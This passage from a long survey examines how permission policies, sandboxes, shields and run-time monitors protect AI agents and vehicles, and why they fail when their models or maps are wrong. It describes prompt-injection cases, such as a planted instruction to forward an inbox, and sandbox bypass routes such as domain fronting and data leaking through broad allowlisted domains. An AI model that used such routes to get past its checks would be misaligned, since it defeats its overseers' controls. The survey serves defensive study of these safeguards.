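A policy language lets people write such rules in a fixed form that a program can check. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a rule allows or forbids a tool under set conditions on its arguments, and specifies what to do after a block. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. For example, a rule might allow send_slack_msg, which posts to the chat service Slack, only when the recipient is "alice".

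When the agent proposes a call, Progent gathers the rules for that tool and checks those that forbid calls before those that allow them. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If none applies, Progent blocks the call, a stricter default than Agentao's. After a block, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message that explains the reason and suggests trying something else. The message lets the agent continue its task.

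The rules can change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, and the initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, which requires three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can limit posts to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule for send_email, so the call fails.

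A language model drafts the policy and its updates, and the planted instruction might persuade it to add send_email. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. Let C(old) and C(new) be the sets of calls they allow. The update is a narrowing if

C(new) ⊆ C(old),

and otherwise it is an expansion. Progent hands this question to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. Here the solver looks for any call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If there is none, the update takes effect at once. If there is one, the update needs approval, even if it also removes ten other calls. Restricting posts to "alice" is a narrowing. Adding send_email is an expansion, whatever reason the model gives for it.

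As a result, the agent's permissions cannot grow without approval. But the comparison is only between policies, and both may fail to fit the world. If the initial policy lets the agent write to anyone, every later policy can do so too without approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees rely on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Approval is also a weak point, because the three tools for the to-do list and the attacker's send_email both reach the policy through text the agent has read, and the approver has to tell them apart. If an operator sets Progent to approve all expansions automatically, the comparison no longer limits the agent's permissions.

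Some attacks break no rules. If a user asks for headphones and a seller's page manipulates the agent into preferring that seller's product, the purchase may satisfy every condition. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope.

### Permissions that run out

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language that also tracks where values came from and how often the agent has used each permission. In their main example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice once, but it doesn't know her address at the start.

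The policy contains an empty slot for the address, which the agent must fill by calling a certain directory tool and using one field of the result. The agent may not send anything until the slot is filled. If a later lookup returns a different address, the slot becomes invalid for the rest of the task. The policy also labels the report confidential and allows the agent to email only public data. A tool named Sanitize copies the approved fields and labels the copy public. If the agent combines that copy with the original report, the result is confidential, because combined data takes the highest confidentiality level of its parts.

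The labels alone would let the agent send Alice any public text, so a further rule requires the message body to come from Sanitize. The agent could still run Sanitize on an attacker's text, use up its one permitted release and send Alice the result, so the paper adds a rule that the input to Sanitize must be the report. Each rule fixes the origin of one more value, but they work only if Sanitize removes what it should and the directory has the right address.

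The agent can take an action only if both the user's list and the application's list permit it. If the user allows two messages and the application allows one, the agent can send one.

Limits on use make the order of permissions matter in a new way. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the policy lists the permissions in that order. It can delete A and then B. Someone then widens the first permission so that it covers either file. Agenra charges each action to the first permission that fits and has a use left, which gives these results:

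| Actions | Original list: B once, A once | Widened list: A or B once, A once |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Both succeed | A uses the first permission, and B fails |
| Delete A, then A again | The second fails | Both succeed |

The change only added a permission, yet it blocks a legitimate sequence and allows one that the old list ruled out. A better rule for choosing which permission to use up would not always help. Suppose one permission covers deleting A or B, another covers deleting A or C, and each works once. If the agent deletes A first, the system must use up one of them without knowing whether the agent will delete B or C next, and either choice may block that deletion.

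Agenra counts a use against the agent's limit before it runs the tool and does not restore it, even if the tool fails. ToolFence restores a use when it can confirm that the call had no effect. Agenra's rule is simpler and guards against sending the report twice, but a brief mail server fault could leave the agent unable to send it.

### File and network limits in coding agents

The rules so far apply to tool calls, but a single call can start a program that takes thousands of actions, so the sandbox has to limit what that program can do. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes boundaries that the user sets in advance so that Claude Code can run commands within them without asking each time. According to slides from UT Austin, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has one setting, sandbox_mode, for the boundary, which the operating system enforces, and another, approval_policy, that determines which actions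 wait for a person's decision.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code's sandbox limits file and network access. Commands may read and write files in the current working folder but may not modify anything outside it. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested domain against the permitted ones and asks the user about new domains. On Linux, the tool bubblewrap enforces the file limits and the tool socat carries traffic to the proxy, according to Anthropic's installation instructions.

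This sandbox covers only the commands that Claude Code runs through Bash, its command-line tool. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files run directly on the user's machine, as do MCP servers and hooks. Permission rules govern the built-in tools. A guide from the University of Vermont points out that Bash commands and the built-in tools can reach the same files, and that restricting one does not automatically restrict the other. For example, a user who blocks the built-in tool from reading a password file may still need to check that a Python script started from the command line cannot open it. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine puts both Bash commands and the built-in tools within one boundary.

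The proxy that enforces the list of permitted domains checks where traffic is going but not what it contains. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data leak out. Programmers need that site for ordinary work, but anyone can open an account there, so a malicious script could upload the user's files to an attacker's project without leaving the permitted domain. The entry is too coarse, like a list that permits send_money without restricting the recipient.

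The proxy also relies on the sandboxed program to identify the host it is contacting, according to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment. In domain fronting, a program names a permitted host on the outside of an encrypted connection and requests a different one inside it. This can work when both hosts use the same delivery network. By default, the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so it can check only the permitted name. Anthropic suggests a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic for users who need a stronger guarantee. The guide also notes that sandboxed programs share the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, so a flaw there could let a program escape, and that using a virtual machine removes this shared core.

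*Beyond permission prompts* claims that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". Anthropic's own technical documentation says that a sandbox reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate the risk, and that any network access can leak whatever the agent can read. This weaker claim fits the known gaps better.

When a command tries to reach an unlisted domain, the user can refuse, allow it once or add the domain to the allowlist permanently. With a permanent entry, the user isn't asked about that domain again, but the entry remains after the task ends, so it can become a false permission in the same way as the lapsed domain.

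## What does a safety proof promise if the map is wrong?

Progent's solver can prove that a new policy allows nothing that the old one ruled out. Engineers can also prove statements about moving machines, such as that a train will never pass a certain point. Such a proof shows that if the world behaves as modelled, the machine never reaches a forbidden state. A mismatch between the world and the model can make that condition false, and the proof then guarantees nothing about the real machine.

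Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from a simple train. It must stop by its "end of movement authority", a point on the track that the network's scheduler assigns. Let e be this point, x the train's position, v its speed and B its braking rate. Stopping takes a distance of v²/2B, so the train can still stop in time if

x + v²/2B ≤ e.

At each control cycle, the driver may brake, or may accelerate if enough track would remain to brake afterwards. The proof shows that if the train starts within this limit and moves as the equations describe, it never passes e, whichever permitted action the driver chooses.

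The proof takes e as given. If the scheduler enters the wrong point, the theorem is still true, but stopping by e may no longer keep the train safe. In the notation used earlier, let A(M) be the set of actions that would be acceptable if the world matched the map. The proof establishes that P(M) ⊆ A(M), while safety requires P(M) ⊆ A(W). This requires a further premise, such as A(M) ⊆ A(W), which means that every action acceptable on the map is also acceptable in the world. A wrong map can still satisfy this premise. If it puts the end of the track 15 m too early, the train stops short, which is a false refusal, but the guarantee still holds.

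In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) prove that collisions with stationary obstacles cannot occur "as long as the robot fits to the model". They add that verification cannot show whether the model is realistic. A proof is still useful because it covers every possible run of the model, while a test covers only the scenarios someone thought to try.

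### Shielding

Shielding uses a model to filter the actions of an agent that learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The agent learns to save energy, and the shield has to keep the tank from overflowing or running dry.

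The designer first writes an abstract model of the tank that includes the water level, the valve and the possible flows, but leaves out the heater's energy use, which doesn't affect safety. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the agent sets the valve and an opponent picks any flow the model allows. The program finds the winning region, which is the set of all states from which the agent can keep the tank safe forever, however the opponent plays. While the agent runs, a filter blocks any action that could take the tank out of this region.

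Opening the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve can close again. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. Similarly, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice after the agent has made it. Either way, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. This minimizes false refusals, as long as the model is right. Now suppose a maintenance crew fits a pump that delivers 3 litres per second. The shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank may have taken in 9 litres and overflowed.

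The agent also wins the game if the environment behaves in a way the model rules out, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In the tank example, all such cases lead to a single "paradise state", where the agent has won for good. Every action there counts as safe, so the shield would allow any of them. Unless the designer adds a separate response, the shield stops protecting the tank once there is evidence that the model is wrong.

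### ModelPlex: checking the model at run time

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) write in *ModelPlex* that "all bets are off" if the real system does not fit the model. Their method derives monitors from a model already proved safe, and these monitors test whether the machine's observed behaviour fits that model.

They also use a water tank, with a maximum level m. The controller sets the net flow f and runs again within ε seconds. If the current level is x, the flow must satisfy

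−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Suppose m is 10 litres, the tank holds 9.5, and ε is one second. The flow can then be at most 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex derives three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. It would reject a flow of 0.8 and substitute an action already proved safe.
- The model monitor compares the last two measurements. After one second at 0.5 litres per second, the level should have risen from 9.5 to 10. A reading of 9.2 would point to something outside the model, such as a leak. In practice the monitor must allow some slack for effects that the model neglects.
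- The prediction monitor looks one cycle ahead and allows for deviations up to a stated bound. If the real flow can exceed the command by 0.1, a command of 0.5 could overfill the tank, so the monitor rejects it.

The prediction monitor is necessary because the tank may already be unsafe by the time the model monitor detects a deviation. When any monitor's check fails, a fallback takes over, and choosing a good one is a separate problem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains that passing the model monitor's check is enough because the later measured state inherits the safety proof if the model can lead to it from the earlier one. Guaranteeing a timely fallback also requires a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer say no safety guarantee is possible without such a limit.

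The tank's monitors sample the flow, the level and the time, but not the tank's capacity, m, which is a fixed number in the model. If someone swaps the tank for one that holds 9.8 litres, the controller still fills it to 10. Each reading matches the prediction until water spills over the rim. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines that cannot measure everything, but the monitors still detect violations of the model through their physical effects.

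A monitor like this therefore misses any fact that doesn't affect its measurements. If a city closes a street at midnight without putting up a barrier, a car's speed and position on that street still fit the model. The monitor also misses a change farther ahead, such as a trench 200 m up the road, until it affects something the car measures. Detectors that compare the map with camera images can catch some of these changes earlier.

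### A boundary 15 metres too far away

Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop. The map shows a boundary 50 m ahead, so the vehicle is right at the limit of what the proof allows, and it starts to brake. The true boundary is only 35 m ahead. The vehicle's speed there is

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 35) = √120 ≈ 11 m/s,

or about 39 km/h. A ModelPlex monitor that measured only position, speed and braking would find nothing wrong on the way, because the vehicle slows exactly as the model predicts. A camera that detected the true boundary after braking began would not help either, since the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can.

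If the map puts the boundary d metres too far away, a vehicle at the limit crosses the true boundary at a speed of √(2Bd), where B is the braking rate, provided the true boundary is still ahead when braking starts. Even an error of 1 m gives a crossing speed of 2.8 m/s.

The usual remedy is a safety margin. If the designer expects errors of up to 15 m, the software subtracts 15 m from every mapped distance. At a mapped distance of 50 m, the vehicle must then be able to stop within 35 m, which limits its speed to √(2 × 4 × 35), or about 16.7 m/s. Other margins give these results:

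| Margin | Permitted speed at a mapped distance of 50 m | Result if the true boundary is 15 m closer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 m/s | Crosses it at 11.0 m/s |
| 5 m | 19.0 m/s | Crosses it at 8.9 m/s |
| 10 m | 17.9 m/s | Crosses it at 6.3 m/s |
| 15 m | 16.7 m/s | Stops at it |
| 25 m | 14.1 m/s | Stops 10 m before it |

The margin restricts the vehicle at every boundary, including those the map has right. With a 15 m margin, the vehicle drives about a sixth slower at this point and stops 15 m short of a correctly mapped boundary. If that boundary is the edge of a loading bay, the vehicle never reaches the bay. Sideways margins are even more restrictive. A margin of 10 cm on each side of a 3.5 m lane leaves 3.3 m, which is plenty for a car, but a margin of 1 m leaves only 1.5 m, which is too narrow for most cars.

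A real controller also needs extra distance to allow for the delay between its decisions. Under the train rule of Feng and colleagues, a vehicle at 20 m/s that may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second before its next decision needs about 65 m of room, even with a perfect map.

A safety margin can be less restrictive if it varies with the uncertainty. In the existing European Train Control System, the confidence interval around a train's position grows as the train travels and resets when it passes a new reference location, according to Europe's Rail's *Operational requirements and system capabilities of an ASTP system* (2025). A braking-curve tool from the European Union Agency for Railways, ERA (2022), takes the inaccuracy of the distance and speed measurements as inputs. These allowances cover errors in measuring the train's position and speed, so they don't protect against a wrong endpoint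 in the track data unless someone adds a margin for that too.

### Errors that have no distance

A margin works if the map contains the boundary and the designer can say how far off it might be. Mitsch and colleagues, for example, prove that their robot stays safe when its location is uncertain, provided the uncertainty has a known bound. If the map omits a road closure, there is no boundary to measure a margin from. The closure could be anywhere on the road, so a margin that covered every possibility would keep the vehicle from moving at all. The vehicle could instead drive only as fast as its sensors can confirm that the road ahead is clear, but its safety would then depend on the sensors, which may not detect a closure that exists only in a traffic order.

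The same applies to a tool that doesn't match its description. If a tool described as read-only deletes files, calling it more cautiously doesn't make the deletion safe. Margins can help with an agent's numerical limits. If a payment may attract a fee of up to $5, capping the payment at $95 keeps the total within $100. But a margin on the amount doesn't prevent the payment from going to the wrong person.

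### Shields for uncertain models

Most shields assume that the designer knows how the environment behaves wherever safety depends on it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a strong assumption. Several recent methods relax it, and they differ in what they still assume.

Feng and colleagues let the machine learn some of the numbers in the model. In one version of their train model, the brakes may respond more weakly than commanded, and an unknown disturbance may push the train forward. Suppose the controller can command 4 m/s² of braking, and the known bounds are that the brakes deliver at least 80 per cent of that and the disturbance takes away at most 0.2 m/s². The guaranteed braking is then 3 m/s², which permits a speed of about 17.3 m/s with 50 m left to stop. If measurements later improve the bounds to 95 per cent and 0.05 m/s², the guaranteed braking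 rises to 3.75 m/s² and the permitted speed to about 19.4 m/s.

Each such estimate has a small chance of being wrong, and the shield keeps the total chance of error within a set limit, such as one in a million. The agent may not choose measurements by their values, because it could then keep only the favourable ones. In another version, the train learns the slope of the track as it goes. Both versions treat the endpoint e as known, so the shield would still let the train drive up to a wrongly mapped boundary, even if its estimate of the brakes were very accurate.

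*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) deals with hidden properties, such as friction, that can change between runs. Its shield estimates these properties from the machine's recent movements, predicts the next state, and adds a margin based on the error in its recent predictions. The theory bounds the long-run average rate of violations, so a single run can still end in a crash. *ProSh* (2025) uses no explicit model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned function estimates risk.

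Other methods learn the probability of each outcome from samples. The simplest approach treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead compute a range for each probability and build a shield that keeps the chance of a violation below a chosen limit for every combination of probabilities within the ranges. The guarantee holds if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, and they set the ranges so that this is the case with 95 per cent confidence.

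In simulations, including a Pacman game, the shields based on simple frequencies often missed the safety target when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the target wherever the program could build them. With few samples, the robust shields earned lower rewards, and in one version of Pacman the ranges were at first too wide to build a shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to measure rare failures, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the experiment.

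A road closure missing from the map is a problem for this method too. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that sampling alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. By their formula, an outcome that never occurs in 1,000 trials could still have a probability of almost 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence for that one estimate. They therefore assume either that the possible outcomes are known or that none has a probability below a stated minimum. The samples must also come from the world in which the agent will act, and last month's drives don't show a road that closed this morning.

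*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rebuilds its shield as the agent gathers experience during training. The optimistic version of the shield treats almost all actions as safe at first, much as a robot with a blank obstacle map treats all ground as clear. The first update comes only after 1,000 episodes.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) examines a model with a false logical assumption. A controller must run a mine's pump when the water is high and keep it off when there is methane, which the pump could ignite. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. In deployment they do, and no controller can then obey both rules. A fixed shield that enforced both rules complied in every training run but in none of the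 deployment runs. The adaptive system detects the broken assumption, pauses the agent and rewrites the rules so that the pump must run at high water only if there is no methane. It complied in every training and deployment run.

Georgescu and colleagues measure compliance against the repaired rules, which are weaker than the original ones because they let the mine stay flooded while methane is present. To prove that the water will eventually clear, they had to add the assumption that methane-free periods long enough for pumping will keep occurring. The repair also starts only after the system has observed a violation. The mine's controller can detect water and methane together because it receives readings for both, but a car has no such reading for a closure that nobody has marked on the road.

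## How often is the map wrong, and in what ways?

How much those guarantees are worth in practice depends on how often the map differs from the world. Maps go wrong in five main ways:

| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The world changed | A city paints a new crosswalk after the survey |
| Something was left out | A developer omits the hint that a tool can delete data |
| The entry is too coarse | An allowlist permits github.com, where anyone can open an account |
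| The data were lost or miscopied | A keep-out mask fails to load, so the robot may enter the forbidden area |
| Someone falsified the data | An attacker copies a trusted tool's description onto a different tool |

Errors with the same cause can have different effects. For example, GitHub's MCP server lets an agent create a code repository by giving only a name. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), version 1.4 makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. If an agent prepares the call for version 1.3 and version 1.4 carries it out, code meant to be public stays private, which is a nuisance. If the agent prepares the call for 1.4 but the operator has gone back to 1.3, the call exposes code meant to be private.

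### How often lanes and crosswalks change

Lambert and Hays measured change on city streets using five months of data from Argo AI's fleet of self-driving cars. They divided six US cities into 30 m × 30 m tiles and counted a tile as changed if its lane geometry or a crosswalk changed during that time. Three panels of reviewers identified, confirmed and characterised the changes. Cars can miss changes on streets they rarely visit, so the main figures cover only tiles that the fleet visited at least five times. Including every tile it visited at least once gives a lower bound on the share of tiles that changed.

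| City | Changed tiles per 1,000 (five or more visits) | Changed tiles per 1,000 (one or more visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Detroit | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Miami | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Austin | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Pittsburgh's rate is about ten times Palo Alto's, so a company cannot assume that a rate measured in one city will hold in another.

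Lambert and Hays also estimated how often a car encounters a change. They divided the number of tiles where the fleet observed a change by the number of tiles it entered, which gave about 0.0055 per cent, or one tile in 18,124. They included changes that a car saw but didn't drive over, since these can still affect how it should drive.

This rate can be converted into a distance. If a car drives straight across each tile, and each tile crossed counts once, the distance per encounter is

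18,124 × 30 m ≈ 544 km ≈ 340 miles.

At the published rate, 1,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day would encounter about 300 changed tiles a day, or roughly one every 330 miles. This distance is calculated from the rate, not measured. It also depends on how quickly the operator corrects its maps, because a car with an uncorrected map encounters the same change every time it passes.

Lambert and Hays's figures cover surface streets in cities, not highways, and exclude traffic signs, which they left to the car's object recognition. Most importantly, the figures exclude temporary changes such as lanes closed for roadworks, which Lambert and Hays call far more frequent in urban areas than permanent ones. They give no rate for temporary changes, but with those included, a car must encounter a road that differs from its map more often than once every 340 miles, perhaps much more often. The data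 are also several years old, recorded between May 2020 and March 2021.

The rates also don't separate false permissions from false refusals. One common change was a four-way junction going from one crosswalk to four. A car relying on the old map would be free to drive through the three new crosswalks without watching for pedestrians. Another was a junction losing its only crosswalk when the road was repaved, in which case the car would only be more cautious than necessary.

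### Tool descriptions that don't match the code

A software agent usually cannot see a tool's code, so it chooses tools by their descriptions, and users approve tools on the same basis. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked how often descriptions and code disagree. Of the 19,200 tools they extracted from 2,214 Python servers on several online marketplaces, 2,170 had no description. One likely reason is that the standard Python software can fill in the description from a comment in the code, and some developers never write the comment.

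For each remaining tool, their program collected the main function and the helper functions it calls, up to three levels down. It then asked a language model whether the description and the code were consistent, and separately whether they were inconsistent, because models tend to lean towards the answer a question suggests. If the two answers conflicted, the program used another prompt to weigh the reasons given for each.

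The program flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.9 per cent of all the tools and 11.2 per cent of those it could check. Flagged tools appeared on 35 per cent of the servers. To test the program, the researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand, and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed cases. Each miss affects the estimated total more than each false alarm, because there were about eight times as many unflagged tools as flagged ones. If the same error rates hold throughout, the program missed about 380 tools and the true share is nearer 13 per cent of those it checked, though an estimate based on only five misses is uncertain.

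About three quarters of the cases concerned what the tool does, and the rest were side effects that the description leaves out. In the most common type, at 35 per cent, the code does less than the description states. Often the agent just picks a useless tool and the task fails. The mismatch is more serious when the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool is described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a currency exchange, but its code places the order straight away. Another is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service. A user who approved either tool based on its description has not agreed to what the code does.

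The errors cluster by server. Servers with three or more flagged tools made up 8 per cent of the sample but accounted for 60 per cent of the cases, and tools on the same server tended to have the same type of error. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat their habits and reuse templates from one tool to the next.

Missing safety hints are more common than false descriptions. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random and found that 58.8 per cent of their tools omitted the optional safety annotations, compared with 41.5 per cent in a hand-picked set of servers. Studies that select servers known to work can therefore make the ecosystem look better documented than it is.

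Deliberate falsification is harder to count. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the source code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions containing hidden instructions to the model and found none. The search looked for known text patterns, so it could miss disguised instructions.

### Tools that change after approval

A description that was accurate when the user approved it may not stay accurate. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers. The snapshots were taken over 89 days and covered 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9 per cent of server records had changed in some way, and 3.3 per cent had a new description.

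It is easy to overestimate such rates. On a typical day, 1.465 per cent of the records changed. If each change affected a random server, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36 per cent,

three times the measured figure. The formula fails because the same servers change again and again. The most active 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of all changes, while about three quarters of the servers never changed. Anyone who extends the five-month road rates to several years should be equally careful, since a city may dig up the same street twice.

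Kraishan used the registry's version history instead. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6 per cent, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or the destination changed. In most of these cases, only the wording of a description had changed. The 370 servers (4.2 per cent) that moved to a different host under the same name are a greater concern. An agent that connects to such a server sends its requests to a new destination, as with the lapsed domain in the earlier example, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

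The two studies' rates differ partly because Bharti followed all the servers present at the start of each 30-day period, whereas Kraishan looked only at servers that had published at least two versions, over as long as eleven months. Neither could see changes to the tools, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, collected tool definitions from 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, by installing each release and requesting its list of tools. They compared each release with the next and found 1,197 cases where a tool's input schema had changed. In 580 of these, every call that worked before still worked, so a developer would call the change compatible. But 412 of the 580 also let the agent send input that the earlier schema didn't allow.

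In one such case, a tool for running commands on the user's computer accepted only a command and a time limit. The next release also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Different shells can interpret the same text differently, so a rule written for one shell no longer determines what will run.

The study compares schemas much as Progent's solver compares policies. Many of the 412 additions were harmless, such as a new limit on the number of search results. Two of the researchers therefore labelled the new or widened arguments by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They found at least 76 changes that affected what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs.

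Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products that handle MCP tools, including software libraries, coding applications and a security scanner. They could determine how six of them behaved when a tool's schema widened, and none of the six prompted the user to approve the tool again. They could not determine this for the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor.

The sample consists of official servers and the most downloaded servers from other developers, and a few packages dominate it. An automatic labeller that relied on argument names flagged 84 changes, 62 of them from two packages. The study therefore shows that such changes happen in widely used software, but it cannot show how common they are across all servers and doesn't claim to.

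A tool's behaviour can change even when its definition doesn't. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers eleven times over eleven weeks, with the version numbers fixed. Seven tools (12 per cent) gave responses that differed from their recorded ones, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. The sample is small, and a different response doesn't necessarily mean that the tool did anything unauthorised. The test would also miss a tool that secretly copied the user's data elsewhere but returned the usual answer.

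### Permissions that go unused

A list can also grant much more than the agent needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a separate finding that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permission than they needed. Both figures describe ordinary software accounts and scripts, so they are evidence of how people grant permissions rather than how agents behave.

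*SkillScope* (2026) provides a figure more directly about agents. It examined 68,312 "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Its software flagged 8,328 skills that might take actions beyond what the task required, and then confirmed this for 6,590, or 9.6 per cent of all the skills examined. This is far below the 99.8 per cent for workflows, but that figure counts any workflow that holds a permission it doesn't need, whereas *SkillScope* looks for actions that the task doesn't call for.

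Whether a permission is necessary depends on the task, and *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing permissions. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to rename a function, and an instruction file in the project also tells it to upload an archive to another computer. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run the transfer program and contact the other computer. *Aletheia* runs the task with all three permissions, then again with one removed. If the renamed function passes the same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission. The method flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in a test set and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Researchers could use this method to measure excess permission in agents, but these results don't provide a rate for agents in everyday use.

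A permission can be unnecessary without being false. Let N be the set of actions that a job needs. Excess permissions are the actions in P(M) but outside N, and many of them may still lie in A(W). For example, a user may be happy for an agent to read a folder that today's task doesn't involve. Excess permissions matter because they determine how much an agent can do if it makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

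### Web allowlists and the size of an entry

The largest test of allowlists predates today's agents. A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), which often lists the domains from which the page may load scripts. It is mainly meant to stop cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone inserts their own script into a page that other people visit. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched an index of about 100 billion web pages and found CSPs on 1.68 million hosts. Many sites used identical policies, so 26,011 were distinct.

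An attacker could bypass 94.7 per cent of the distinct policies. Some failed for reasons unrelated to the list, such as allowing any script written directly into the page. But in 75.8 per cent of the distinct policies, the list of script sources itself allowed a bypass. Of the 15 domains that sites listed most often for scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could use.

Permitting a whole domain is too coarse because a domain can hold thousands of files, and an attacker needs only one that is unsafe. Some domains offer JSONP, an older kind of data service that returns data wrapped in code and lets the requester choose part of that code. An attacker can use this to make a permitted domain deliver a script the attacker chose. Other domains host copies of programming libraries that can run instructions hidden in the text of a page. The site's owner may have listed the domain for one harmless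 file without knowing about the others.

A longer list is more likely to include an unsafe domain. If one domain in five hosts an unsafe file and a site lists ten domains chosen independently, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended approving individual scripts instead of domains. Each time the server sends a page, it generates a random value, called a nonce, and attaches it to every approved script. The browser runs only scripts with the right value, which an attacker cannot guess. The policy can instead identify an approved script by its hash, a short fingerprint of the script's exact contents. The paper also proposed a setting called "strict-dynamic", which lets an approved script load others that it needs. The major browsers have since adopted this setting, and Google now recommends policies based on nonces or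 hashes over lists of domains.

ToolFence similarly approves a payment to one recipient instead of the whole send_money tool. Finer entries still depend on whoever issues them. For example, if a website attaches its nonce to a script that an attacker has altered, the browser will run the script.

### Comparing the road and software figures

The figures for road maps and tool lists measure different things, so they do not show that tool lists are wrong a thousand times as often. The road figure of 0.0055 per cent is a rate per tile entered, so busy streets count for more. The tool figure of 9.9 per cent is a share of the tools in a collection, so a tool that nobody uses counts as much as one that agents call a million times a day. Comparing the two would require data on how often agents call each tool, which none of these studies measured.

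If a user installed five servers at random from the collection that Shi, Zhang and colleagues studied, the chance that at least one had a flagged tool would be 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88 per cent. This estimate is rough because it relies on an assumption much like the one behind the 340 miles, and people don't choose servers at random. Because the errors cluster, a user's actual risk depends heavily on which servers they install, as a car's risk depends on whether it drives in Pittsburgh or Palo Alto.

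The two kinds of study also have different limitations. The road study can detect a change only if a car drove near it, but a reviewer could then compare the map with pictures of the street. The software studies can examine thousands of tools quickly, but most of them compare a tool's description with another description or with code, without running the tool. None of them measures what each user intended to allow. A tool that behaves exactly as described may still be a false permission if the user would have refused that action in the case at hand.

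## What happened when cars met roads their permissions did not fit?

A wrong map entry does no harm until a vehicle acts on it. Much of the public evidence of this happening comes from US recalls and crash investigations. Manufacturers that find a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They write these reports themselves, so the causes stated in Waymo's recalls are the company's own account. Unlike in an ordinary recall, Waymo owns all the affected cars and can change their software, their map or the conditions in which they may drive without calling in any owners.

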